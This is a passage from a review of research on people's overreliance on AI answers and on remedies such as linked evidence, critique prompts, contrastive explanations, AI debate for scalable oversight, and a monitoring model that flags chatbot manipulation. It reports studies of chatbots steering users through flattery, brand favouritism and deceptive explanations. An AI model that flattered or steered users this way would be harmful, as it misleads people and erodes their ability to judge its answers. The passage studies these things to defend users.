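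Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, 83% of those with a consistent one and about 73% of those with none, so a contradiction mostly cancelled the harm the explanation would have done.

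This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between replies with and without links. The contradictions arose by chance, on only three questions, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so it is unclear whether contradictions would also put people off right answers.

An explanation can make an answer easy to check without leading people to check it. Seven in ten people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, even though noticing that 213 is about half of 430 takes a moment and no outside knowledge. A reader has to compare the numbers to find the contradiction, and someone who already thinks the answer is right has little reason to do that.

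### Evidence in the same window

Opening a link takes the reader away from the answer to a page that may be long. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, removed much of this burden. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. The AI judged half of the claims correctly. Two evidence documents appeared beside each verdict, and participants could open them with a click.

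Participants decided within five minutes whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. All of them saw the verdict and a certainty percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, which pointed to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. A third saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
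|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The type of explanation did not reliably change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. In all three groups, people used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, so they told the two apart much better than people did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They also used the evidence far more. Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

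Easier access to evidence probably explains part of this, but the study can't show how much, because every participant had the documents. Participants could also choose to do more research, which is an easier way to avoid a wrong verdict than committing to the opposite answer. The instructions asked them to imagine they were about to publish an assessment, which may have made them more careful.

People with explanations opened fewer documents but were not reliably more likely to use wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted or summarised the relevant passages, which showed readers where to look, so some may have found enough information in the explanation or in a single document. Like the argument diagrams that Villavicencio and colleagues tested, the explanations seem to have replaced some checking without making judgments clearly better or worse.

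When evidence is easy to check, people may also not need the AI's answer. In an early version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. Participants read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A system that quoted selectively could mislead readers this way.

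### Paying people to check

The inequality predicts that people will check more when they have more to lose from a mistake, as the 50-cent mazes suggest. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments on cognitive surrender are also relevant. Their theory adds "System 3" to the fast and slow systems of thought. System 3 is AI that works outside the brain and can support or replace a person's own thinking. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in decisions today as intuition and deliberation.

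According to press accounts of the experiments, people rejected 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers under ordinary conditions, and 42% when they earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This increase suggests that surrender is not a fixed habit and that people could have checked more answers than they usually did.

Payment and feedback were introduced together, so the figures don't show which of them mattered. Payment raises L, the loss from a wrong answer. Feedback raises p, the user's estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong. Feedback may have accounted for much of the effect, since it was enough to make the students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment warier of a bad adviser. The rejection figures also cover only wrong answers, so they can't show whether people became more discerning or just more sceptical.

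Even with both changes, people did not reject most of the wrong answers, although the puzzles were short enough to work through. The rewards may have been too small. Or the wrong answers may have been the ones that come to mind first, so people who got them from the chatbot felt no doubt. In that case p is close to zero, and so is the left side of the inequality, however large L is. Paying Tom ten times as much for the right price would not make him check an answer he is sure of.

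### Mistakes that only some readers can see

Explanations reduced overreliance in the large mazes but increased it in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The difference makes sense if an explanation helps people who can see its mistake and misleads people who can't. Everyone could see when a line went through a wall of the maze, but most people couldn't tell when a fluent paragraph on an unfamiliar subject contained a false fact.

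Adding a calculation to the assistant's reply about the coat could help one reader catch the mistake and make another more likely to accept it. "The changes cancel" gives the reader nothing to test. Suppose the assistant wrote instead, "The price rises from 100 to 120. Taking 20% off 120 gives 100." The mistake is now in one short calculation. Tom knows how to take 20% of 120, so he may well notice that the answer should be 96. A reader who is unsure about percentages may trust the reply more than before because it shows two neat steps with numbers in them.

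Average results then depend on who takes part, so two sound experiments could report opposite effects of the same explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people accept the wrong price when they aren't shown the calculation. When they are shown it, acceptance falls to 20% among readers who can spot the mistake and rises to 75% among those who can't. Overall acceptance falls to 53% if 40% of readers can spot the mistake, but rises to about 70% if only 10% can.

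An answer that is easy to check can raise acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones, which a general warning can't be relied on to do. For example, when a price rises by 25% and then falls by 20%, Tom can use the explanation "100 becomes 125, and 20% of 125 is 25" to confirm that "unchanged" is correct.

Designers could make explanations safer by showing each calculation and quoting the supporting passage next to each claim. But readers can only test what the explanation contains. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. A reader may therefore find no fault in the stated steps when the mistake lies elsewhere, as it would in an explanation written to deceive.

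More accurate AI makes this remedy less necessary and harder to apply. If the chance of an error falls from 10% to 1%, a check has to take a tenth of the time to remain worthwhile. At 1%, Ruth's sum would have to take less than six seconds. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be the ones readers find hardest to see.

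## Asking users to criticise the AI's argument

Users may see no reason to check an answer even when it is easy to check. Designers can give them a reason with a critique prompt, which instructs them to examine a particular part of the AI's argument before accepting its answer.

Waiting periods and commit-first designs slow users down but leave them to decide what to think about. A critique prompt points them to a possible weakness in the argument. This may be a premise (something the argument takes for granted), the inference (the step from the premises to the conclusion), or an alternative that the argument leaves out.

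| Part of the argument | Prompt for the coat example | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | "What has to be true for the two changes to cancel?" | That they must be the same amount of money, and that the second 20% is a share of 120 |
| Inference | "Would the same reasoning work if both changes were 100%?" | That 100% off means free, so the price would double and then fall to zero |
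| Missing alternative | "What other answer could be right, and how would you rule it out?" | That the price could have ended up lower, and how to work it out |

The premise prompt addresses Tom's mistake directly, but it may not help him. He thinks of 20% as the same amount both times, so he could reply that the two changes have to be equal, and that they are. The inference prompt needs almost no arithmetic, but only because the designer chose 100% as the test case, which requires already knowing where the flaw is. If Tom picked his own case, he might try 10% and decide, without working it out, that those changes cancel too. The prompt about alternatives fits any answer, so a designer can write it without knowing the flaw, but it helps the user least.

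The prompts must also work when the answer is right. If the price rises by 25% and then falls by 20%, the premise prompt should lead a user to confirm that the changes do cancel out.

### Assumptions and "what if" questions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of critique prompt for AI-written plans in an experiment with 214 people. Before producing a document, many AI tools now list the steps they will take, and users can check this list to see whether the tool has interpreted the request correctly.

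Participants completed five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app and reorganising the minutes of a city council. For each task they saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were to use, responded to a prompt, rated them again, and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted it as overreliance when participants missed a planted error in their feedback, and as underreliance when they rejected output that had no error.

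The four groups differed only in the prompt:

- The assumptions group (45 people) opened at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it.
- The "what if" group (50 people) picked the most critical step and considered how the result would change if that step changed or failed.
- The combined group (59 people) did both, starting with assumptions.
- The control group (60 people) clicked a button marked "Proceed".

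The assumptions group overrelied least often and the "what if" group most often. The difference was statistically significant but modest (0.19 on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). No group differed significantly from the control group, so the main analysis does not show that either prompt worked better than none.

The control group, though, was in effect also asked to criticise the AI's work. Its members rated the output twice and wrote feedback on any problems, and they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus. People who use a writing tool in everyday life get no such instruction, so a prompt might help them more.

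There was no sign that examining assumptions made people sceptical of everything. The assumptions group had the lowest rate of underreliance and the control group the highest, although these differences could be chance. Ratings of the tasks' overall cognitive load did not differ reliably among the four groups. People given both prompts did no better than those given only the assumptions prompt, and found them more mentally demanding. Yet people rated the combination the most helpful, which suggests that users' opinions are a poor guide to which prompt to build.

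An appendix to the paper appears to contradict the main result. Ghosh and colleagues estimate there how accurately each group judged the output, using a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between tasks. In the printed figures, the assumptions group was the least accurate.

| Group | Accuracy as printed | 100% minus that figure |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
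| Combined | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 58% | 42% |

The most likely explanation is that the model predicted mistakes instead of correct judgments. Subtracting each figure from 100% puts the groups in the same order as in the unadjusted results. A reversal would also explain why the model's estimates show people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the unadjusted results show them doing worse. But the appendix does not mention a reversal, and its tests give conflicting results on whether the assumptions group differed from the control group (the p-value is 0.002 in one and 0.33 in another). It is therefore still uncertain whether the prompt works better than no prompt.

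### One remedy in two families

Ghosh and colleagues class all these prompts as cognitive forcing functions because users had to respond before continuing. The prompts also direct users to the AI's reasoning, as remedies for persuasion do, so they belong to both families of remedy.

Both prompts made people stop, but the "what if" prompt, unlike the other, did not reduce overreliance. This suggests that stopping is not enough, and that what people think about while they wait also matters. Ghosh and colleagues argue that people can find assumptions in a plan's existing steps, but to imagine a different outcome they have to work its consequences through the whole plan.

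The prompts also differed in how much help they gave. For each step, people in the assumptions group chose between an assumption and a distractor written by GPT-4o, or entered their own. The "what if" questions were fixed templates. The assumptions group may have done better because they were given part of the criticism. If so, the remedy depends on a model that can describe its assumptions accurately.

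The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they worked, and these interviews suggest that the prompts partly corrected deference. Five of the 12 went to the draft first and gave the plan less attention. The prompts led people back to plan steps and source documents they had skipped. One person, who had skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin checking it, went back to a step of the plan and saw that it relied on information missing from the source documents. Someone like this had not been persuaded by the AI's reasons, because they had not yet read them. Six of the 12 preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the "what if" prompt, though one complained that the "what if" prompt interrupted their thinking.

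### Short critiques beside each suggestion

Users may find it easier to respond to a criticism than to think of one. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested "provocations", critiques of one or two sentences that a language model writes to accompany an AI suggestion. In their study, 24 people used an AI tool to draw up shortlists. The user loaded a set of items and stated an objective, and the tool suggested factors for ranking the items. Each time the user applied a factor, the tool reordered the list and marked a new shortlist.

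One group saw only the suggested factors. The other also saw a provocation beside each factor, describing its limitations, risks or biases, or proposing an alternative. For example, if the tool suggested ranking houses by price per square metre, the provocation might be that this favours large houses in unpopular areas. The researchers worded the provocations as plain factual warnings because giving the critic a personality might itself have influenced people.

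Drosos and colleagues found that provocations could lead people to think critically about the AI's suggestions and to reflect on their own thinking. They observed this at every level of Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale that runs from recalling ideas to judging them against criteria. How people experienced the provocations depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they could act on the criticism, and their responsibility in the task.

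The study cannot show that people accepted fewer errors. A shortlist depends on what the user wants, so the researchers had no set of right and wrong factors to count mistakes against. Drosos and colleagues aimed to understand how people experience provocations, and they discuss how hard the effects are to quantify. They were also concerned with a different problem, which they call mechanised convergence, where people who use the same AI tools produce increasingly similar work. A provocation could make a shortlist more personal without making it more accurate.

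Every suggestion came with a provocation, so having one did not mark a suggestion as poor. A user who took every criticism at face value would reject good suggestions along with bad ones, which is blanket scepticism. To benefit, users have to judge which criticisms are serious, and this takes some of the same knowledge as finding the flaws unaided.

### Explanations as questions

Before their study of deceptive explanations, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested a way to make people do part of the reasoning themselves (*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, 2023). Participants judged whether statements were logically valid, either without AI help, with an AI that explained the statement's logic, or with an AI that phrased its explanation as a question.

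In the coat example, the explanation might be "The changes don't cancel, because the second 20% applies to a larger sum." As a question, it would be "If the second 20% applies to a larger sum than the first, do the changes cancel?" Both contain the same clue, but with the question Tom has to draw the conclusion himself.

People who received questions were better at recognising invalid reasoning than those who received explanations or no help. The paper reports 204 participants, while the group's project page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, reports 210. According to that page, the questions also made people more eager to check other sources.

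This is good evidence that the form of an explanation matters, but it is not evidence about overreliance. The AI was always right in this experiment, so no one could accept a wrong answer from it. The reported gain is also for invalid statements. Questions that made people suspicious of every statement would produce the same gain, so discernment also depends on how people judge valid statements.

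The method is harder to apply when the AI is the source of the mistake. The assistant would ask Tom about the larger sum only if it had taken that sum into account, and then it would not have told him that the price was unchanged. An assistant that had missed this would ask something like "If a price goes up by 20% and then down by 20%, don't the changes cancel?" Tom would say yes, and because he had reached the wrong conclusion by his own reasoning, he might hold it more firmly than if the assistant had simply stated it.

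Microsoft cites the experiment in its guidance for designers, *AI-framed questioning*, and describes showing questions beside AI output as a way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such remedies can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's intended users.

### When the reader finds no flaw

The main risk of asking people to criticise an argument is that they may fail to find its flaw and become more confident in a wrong answer. It is reasonable to gain some confidence after finding no flaw, but how much depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed.

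Suppose Tom thinks there is a 70% chance that "unchanged" is right. He looks for a flaw and finds none. He believes he would spot 80% of mistakes and would never find one in a right answer. The chance that the answer is wrong and he misses the flaw is then 30% × 20% = 6%. He would therefore find nothing in 76 cases out of 100, and the answer would be right in 70 of those, so his confidence should rise to 70/76, or 92%.

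If he would really spot the mistake only 20% of the time, the chance that the answer is wrong and he has missed the flaw is 30% × 80% = 24%, and his confidence should rise only to 70/94, or 74%. Because he overrated his ability as a critic, his confidence rose by 22 points when it should have risen by about four. He would also be less likely to check the answer further.

None of the experiments in this section measured this effect directly. Ghosh and colleagues had people rate their confidence in the AI's output after responding to the prompts, but their research questions did not cover these ratings. On their measure of overreliance, the "what if" group missed planted errors more often than the control group, who only clicked "Proceed". The "what if" group could have thought about the plan, seen nothing wrong and felt reassured, but the difference could also be chance. The assumptions group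 missed the fewest errors, so a critique prompt doesn't always wrongly reassure people.

Indirect evidence also suggests that people can misjudge how well they resist bad arguments. In its summary of the study of deceptive explanations, MIT Media Lab reports that misleading reasoning sometimes influenced people more when they were confident in their own knowledge. This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that people who were confidently right were harder to talk out of their answer than unsure people. Both findings can hold if confidence protects people only when they do know the answer. In that case, a critique prompt is most likely to backfire with people who wrongly think they know a subject.

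People who have the chance to test an argument may look for confirmation instead. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) followed 14 students through a semester-long statistics course in which they used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner". The students thought about a problem alone, used ChatGPT to test and refine their arguments, and then reported what had changed in their thinking. Their knowledge of statistics improved, but their scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not. They most often used ChatGPT to validate their work rather than discuss it. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show what caused these results.

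Designers could reduce the risk by asking users to work out a result instead of judging the AI's argument. If the interface asked Tom to write down the price of a 100-euro coat after each change, his answer would contradict the assistant's even if he had not suspected a mistake. No experiment here compared this kind of prompt with an open invitation to criticise. It also suits only claims that users can test by calculation or observation, so it would not help a reader judge an unfamiliar headline.

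Prompting users to criticise an argument may or may not teach them to do so unprompted. Drosos and colleagues cite research by Salomon in which asking students questions at intervals as they read produced a lasting improvement in their reading comprehension. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI helped people immediately but may weaken their own ability to detect misinformation over a period of weeks. Salomon's students had to answer the questions themselves, whereas people in a dialogue can leave much of the criticism to the AI. This may explain the difference, but the studies also tested different skills and used technologies decades apart.

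## Showing users a counterargument

A critique prompt fails when the user looks for a flaw and can't find one. A designer can instead show the objection next to the answer. If Tom reads "20% of 120 is 24, not 20" beside the assistant's reply, he doesn't have to suspect a mistake or know where to look for it. He still has to decide which case is better.

An objection can make the user think the answer is more likely to be wrong, and it can make the answer easier to check by showing which step to look at. It is aimed mainly at people like Tom, but it might also stop Ruth from copying the answer.

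Designs differ in where the objection comes from and when it appears.

| Design | In the price example | When the objection appears |
|---|---|---|
| One model argues both sides | The assistant writes a case for "unchanged" and a case against it | Every time |
| Two models debate | Each model defends one answer and replies to the other | Every time |
| A second system objects | A separate program comments on the assistant's reply | When the second system finds fault |
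| Counter-explanation timed by trust | The assistant answers "unchanged" and adds a reason why that may be wrong | When the user's trust is high |

### Both sides of a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to fool readers, and half of the claims were false.

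There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims. The second read ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, found by a search program. The third read a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT, which had been given the same paragraphs. The fourth read contrastive explanations, in which ChatGPT argued in one paragraph that the claim was true and in another that it was false. The fifth read both the Wikipedia paragraphs and the single explanation. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly.

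| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation were less accurate than chance. Contrastive explanations raised accuracy on the same claims by 21 percentage points, but lowered it by 14 points on claims where the single explanation was right. Both differences were statistically significant.

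People shown a single explanation agreed with ChatGPT on 87% of the claims it got right and 65% of those it got wrong, a ratio of about 1.3. With contrastive explanations the figures were 73% and 44%, a ratio of about 1.7, so discernment improved. Overall accuracy didn't improve, because ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims, which is also the score someone would have got by always copying its verdict. At the rates in the table, people would judge about 69% of all claims correctly with contrastive explanations and 76% with a single one. (Si and colleagues measured 74% with a single explanation.) Contrastive explanations would give higher accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than 40% of claims.

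Contrastive explanations also failed to beat the Wikipedia paragraphs. They did slightly worse where ChatGPT was right and slightly better where it was wrong, but neither difference was reliable. One reason is that ChatGPT could write a convincing case for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins. The paragraph supporting the claim repeated that he ranked third, and the paragraph against it put him fifth. Readers can't tell from the two paragraphs which rank ChatGPT made up, but they may be able to look it up if they have the source. Both paragraphs also drew on the same Wikipedia text, so they gave readers no evidence beyond what the search group had. However, reading the source took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a single explanation.

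Si and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for their judgments. In 42% of them, people compared the strength of the two sides, and in another 27%, the two sides had ended up supporting the same answer. When asked to argue that a certain sled was the only verified original from the film *Citizen Kane*, for instance, ChatGPT acknowledged that there was more than one. Its failure to argue for the wrong answer was a useful clue. People might not get that clue from a model that is better at arguing for whichever side it is given. The study used GPT-3.5, and models have become much more capable since.

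The contrastive group saw a second argument but not ChatGPT's verdict, so the experiment changed two things at once. Users who would have deferred to the verdict no longer could. The gain on wrong answers may have come partly from removing the verdict and partly from adding the opposing argument, and the results can't separate the two effects.

### Debates with a human judge

Unlike contrastive explanations, a debate lets each side attack the other's claims before a judge decides. Irving and colleagues proposed AI debates in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single advocate argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, except that the advocate is usually assigned the wrong answer half of the time.

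Early tests found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. The researchers gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose an answer. The workers saw the story alone, with short excerpts the writers had picked as evidence, or with both the excerpts and the arguments. They were most accurate with the excerpts and no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

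The writers had worked independently, so neither rebutted the other's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this mattered by adding a round of rebuttals. The 16 carefully selected judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. After the rebuttals, they chose the right answer 72% of the time and the wrong one 21%. Without any arguments, the figures were 75% and 17%. These small differences could be chance, but they give no sign of a benefit. When the payment scheme strongly rewarded abstaining, the error rate was about 13% with or without the arguments and rebuttals.

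Four later papers compared debates to arguments from a single advocate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. The table gives the share of human judges' final decisions that were right.

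| Experiment | Who argued | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | 80% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | AI | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 49% | 58% |

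The experiments of 2023 and 2024 may have succeeded where the reading-comprehension studies failed because the text was hidden from the judge, so debaters who quoted it supplied new evidence. In the earlier studies, judges already had the best excerpts, so the arguments added only interpretation. The one comparison in the table where debate didn't help fits this explanation. The AI debaters there quoted the story less than half as densely as the human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition.

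The 2024 paper also examined why judges made mistakes. With a single advocate, the most common problem by far was that the judge failed to draw out the key evidence. In debates, most errors happened because the side with the right answer argued badly, mainly by choosing poor quotations. An opponent therefore does some of the searching that a user with a single advocate would have to do alone, but the user depends on the opponent to do it well.

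In the COVID-19 experiment, debates raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single advocate left it almost unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic, the single advocate lowered accuracy from 63% to 56%. A single advocate also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right, much as Tom became surer of the wrong price.

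Carro and colleagues ran the most recent of these experiments, with 507 participants across five designs and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. People chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. The debate group's accuracy rose significantly, from 41% to 58%, while accuracy in the group with a single advocate fell from 51% to 49%. The evidence for debate over a single advocate is weaker than these changes suggest, because the debate group happened to start well below chance, which left more room to improve, and the final scores differ by only nine points between groups that seem to have had fewer than 100 people each.

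However, people who were more confident after a debate tended to be right more often. Across everyone who had read a debate, Carro and colleagues found that 61% of final answers were right, rising to 74% among those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A user's confidence would therefore help them decide when to seek a better check.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of reading a debate carries over to a related question. Some people read one debate about, say, supersonic aircraft, then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the result was not reliably better than guessing.

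These results overstate how much a debate would help with an AI that is usually right. In the experiment with human advocates, those arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. If advocates argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the advocate argued for the right answer. If the advocate were instead right on 90% of questions and judges reacted in the same way, their accuracy would be 85%, about the same as after a debate.

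### Is it the objection or the disagreement?

A user who learns that a second source disagrees may become more careful without reading the objection. Disagreement alone can show which answers are worth checking. Suppose an assistant and a second program each answer 100 two-option questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On average, they will both be right on 81 questions, both be wrong on one, and disagree on 18. The assistant's answer will be right about 99% of the time when the two agree and half of the time when they disagree.

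This depends on the second program being accurate and making different errors from the assistant. If it is right only 70% of the time, it disagrees with the assistant on 34 questions, and the assistant is right on 27 of them. A user who rejected the assistant's answer at every disagreement would avoid seven mistakes but lose 27 right answers. If both programs have learned from their training text that equal rises and falls cancel out, they will give the same wrong price for the coat, and Tom will see no warning.

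Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested second opinions given without reasons. They asked people to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another person's one-word judgment of each review. Lu and colleagues chose these judgments from people who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

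Second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. Both effects tended to be larger when the second opinion conflicted with the AI more often. A conflicting opinion cut the odds that people followed the AI by about 60 to 75%, whether the AI was right or wrong, which is close to blanket scepticism. People doubted the AI after a conflict even when the other adviser was a poor one. One adviser disagreed with the AI on 70% of the reviews, but the AI was wrong on only a quarter of them, so that adviser was mistaken in at least 45 of every 70 disagreements.

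A second experiment with 516 people told some of them that the second opinions came from another AI model. The stated source made no reliable difference, so people were apparently reacting to the disagreement rather than its source. In two of the four versions, people made significantly less accurate decisions than with no second opinion.

In the first experiment, people followed the AI's wrong answers less often even when the second opinion agreed with those answers, which suggests that the mere presence of a second opinion matters. Such agreement had no reliable effect on their use of right answers. Perhaps seeing two judgments reminded people that judgments can differ and led them to reread the review. People with second opinions from the medium- and low-agreement groups did spend longer on each review.

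Contrastive explanations and debates can't work through disagreement in this way. They always show a case against the answer, so users can't infer from its presence whether the answer is right. If people become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the cause must be what the arguments contain or the extra reading they prompt. The improved ratio in Si and colleagues' experiment and most of the debate results therefore suggest that the improvement comes partly from the arguments' content.

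Researchers can also separate the effect of an opposing case from that of a direct rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a design called double consultancy, in which the judge reads an argument for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. Comparing its results with those of a debate shows how much refutation adds. The judges in that paper were language models, whose reactions may differ from people's. Carro and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested as judges did not show a gain from debates comparable to people's.

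### A second AI that raises the alarm

The monitoring dog that Poonsiriwong and colleagues added to a chatbot comments only when it detects a problem. It runs on a separate open-weight model (one that anyone can download), so it does not depend on the chatbot. The model looks for five patterns, including flattery, favouring a brand, and changing the content of a task beyond what the user intended.

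The warning that worked best made people less likely to follow the chatbot's steering, but hardly any better at noticing manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and awareness after the task did not differ reliably between groups. Flattery was the least noticed and most effective pattern. People flagged 4% of flattering replies and went along with the steering 77% of the time.

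The prompt seems to have made people more cautious without giving them a reason they could recall or apply, which looks more like the effect of a warning than of an argument. A user who follows such a warning is deferring to the second AI, which may be fine if that AI is accurate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which continuous monitoring helped people distinguish true from false content, but monitors that made mistakes steered people away from accurate content.

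### Objecting only when trust is high

Users who see an objection beside every answer may stop reading the objections. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried showing objections only to people whose trust in the AI was high. With help from a simulated AI, laypeople answered school-level science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

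Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the main test, users saw a counter-explanation whenever their trust was above 8. GPT-4o wrote these explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong without rejecting it outright ("but it is possible that..."). At these moments, overreliance fell by 10 to 23% across the three settings: science questions with a well-calibrated AI, the same questions with an overconfident AI, and medical diagnosis. Final accuracy rose by 8 to 20%, and total inappropriate reliance, the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates, fell by 19 to 36%. All of these improvements were statistically significant. Because overreliance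 fell by at most 23%, underreliance must also have fallen in at least one setting.

Showing counter-explanations for every answer helped less. With the overconfident AI, highly trusting people did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw any. People may read counter-explanations more closely when they are rare, and a fixed disclaimer could lose its effect for the same reason.

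The objection's content may not account for the whole gain. In another experiment, making highly trusting people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer, with no objection to read, also reduced overreliance. The paper doesn't directly compare this pause with an objection of the same duration, so it is unclear how much the objection's reasons added.

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1. The model answered each question ten times, and the system chose the most common answer. When a user's trust was high, the system added reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if there was one. Users saw no objection when all ten attempts agreed, so seeing one was evidence that the model was unsure. Among users with high trust, overreliance fell from 56% to 42%. The system also gave users with low trust reasons supporting its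 answer, and their underreliance fell from 65% to 44%.

This method would be hard to use in ordinary chatbots. They don't ask for trust ratings or reveal the right answer after each question, and the researchers could not predict trust well from session records. The results also leave out people like Tom, whose own first answer would have matched the AI's. He accepted this reply because of the reason it gave and may not trust the assistant much in general, in which case a system that looks for high trust would not intervene.

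### When the right answer meets a good objection

An objection does harm when it sounds right but the answer it challenges is correct. If a price rises by 25% and then falls by 20%, the correct answer is "unchanged". A second model could object that the cut applies to a higher price than the rise did, so it must take off more than the rise added. That objection is wrong because the two changes are the same amount, but it closely resembles the correct objection to the coat's price. Tom is likely to find it convincing if he has just learned his lesson from the coat.

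Presenting the two sides in the same format adds a second problem, false balance. Two paragraphs of equal length make the question look open, even when one side is much more likely to be right. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the contrastive version left out ChatGPT's verdict, which was right 78% of the time, so readers lost useful information as well as an answer they might have copied. A designer could restore that information by stating which answer the system favours and how often it is right on such questions. That would help people who use the figure sensibly, but it would also let Ruth copy the favoured answer without reading either paragraph.

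In their third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues tried to prevent underreliance by showing a second opinion only when the user clicked a button. Among everyone who had the button, overreliance still fell and underreliance still rose. Among those who used it at least once, however, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, provided that the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for another view probably differ from people who don't, although Lu and colleagues compared them with similar people in the control group. Ruth and Tom would probably never click the button, because neither of them doubts the price.

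## Warning and inoculating users before they read the AI's argument

Users may already find the AI's answer convincing by the time they see a counterargument beside it. Designers can also intervene before users read the argument. A forewarning tells users that a message may try to influence them. An inoculation also presents a weakened example of the misleading argument and refutes it.

### What an inoculation contains

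The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. He proposed that a weakened argument against a belief prompts people to build a defence of it, as a weakened virus prompts the body to make antibodies. The defence depends on people recognising that their belief is open to attack (threat) and working out an answer before they meet the attack at full strength (refutational preemption).

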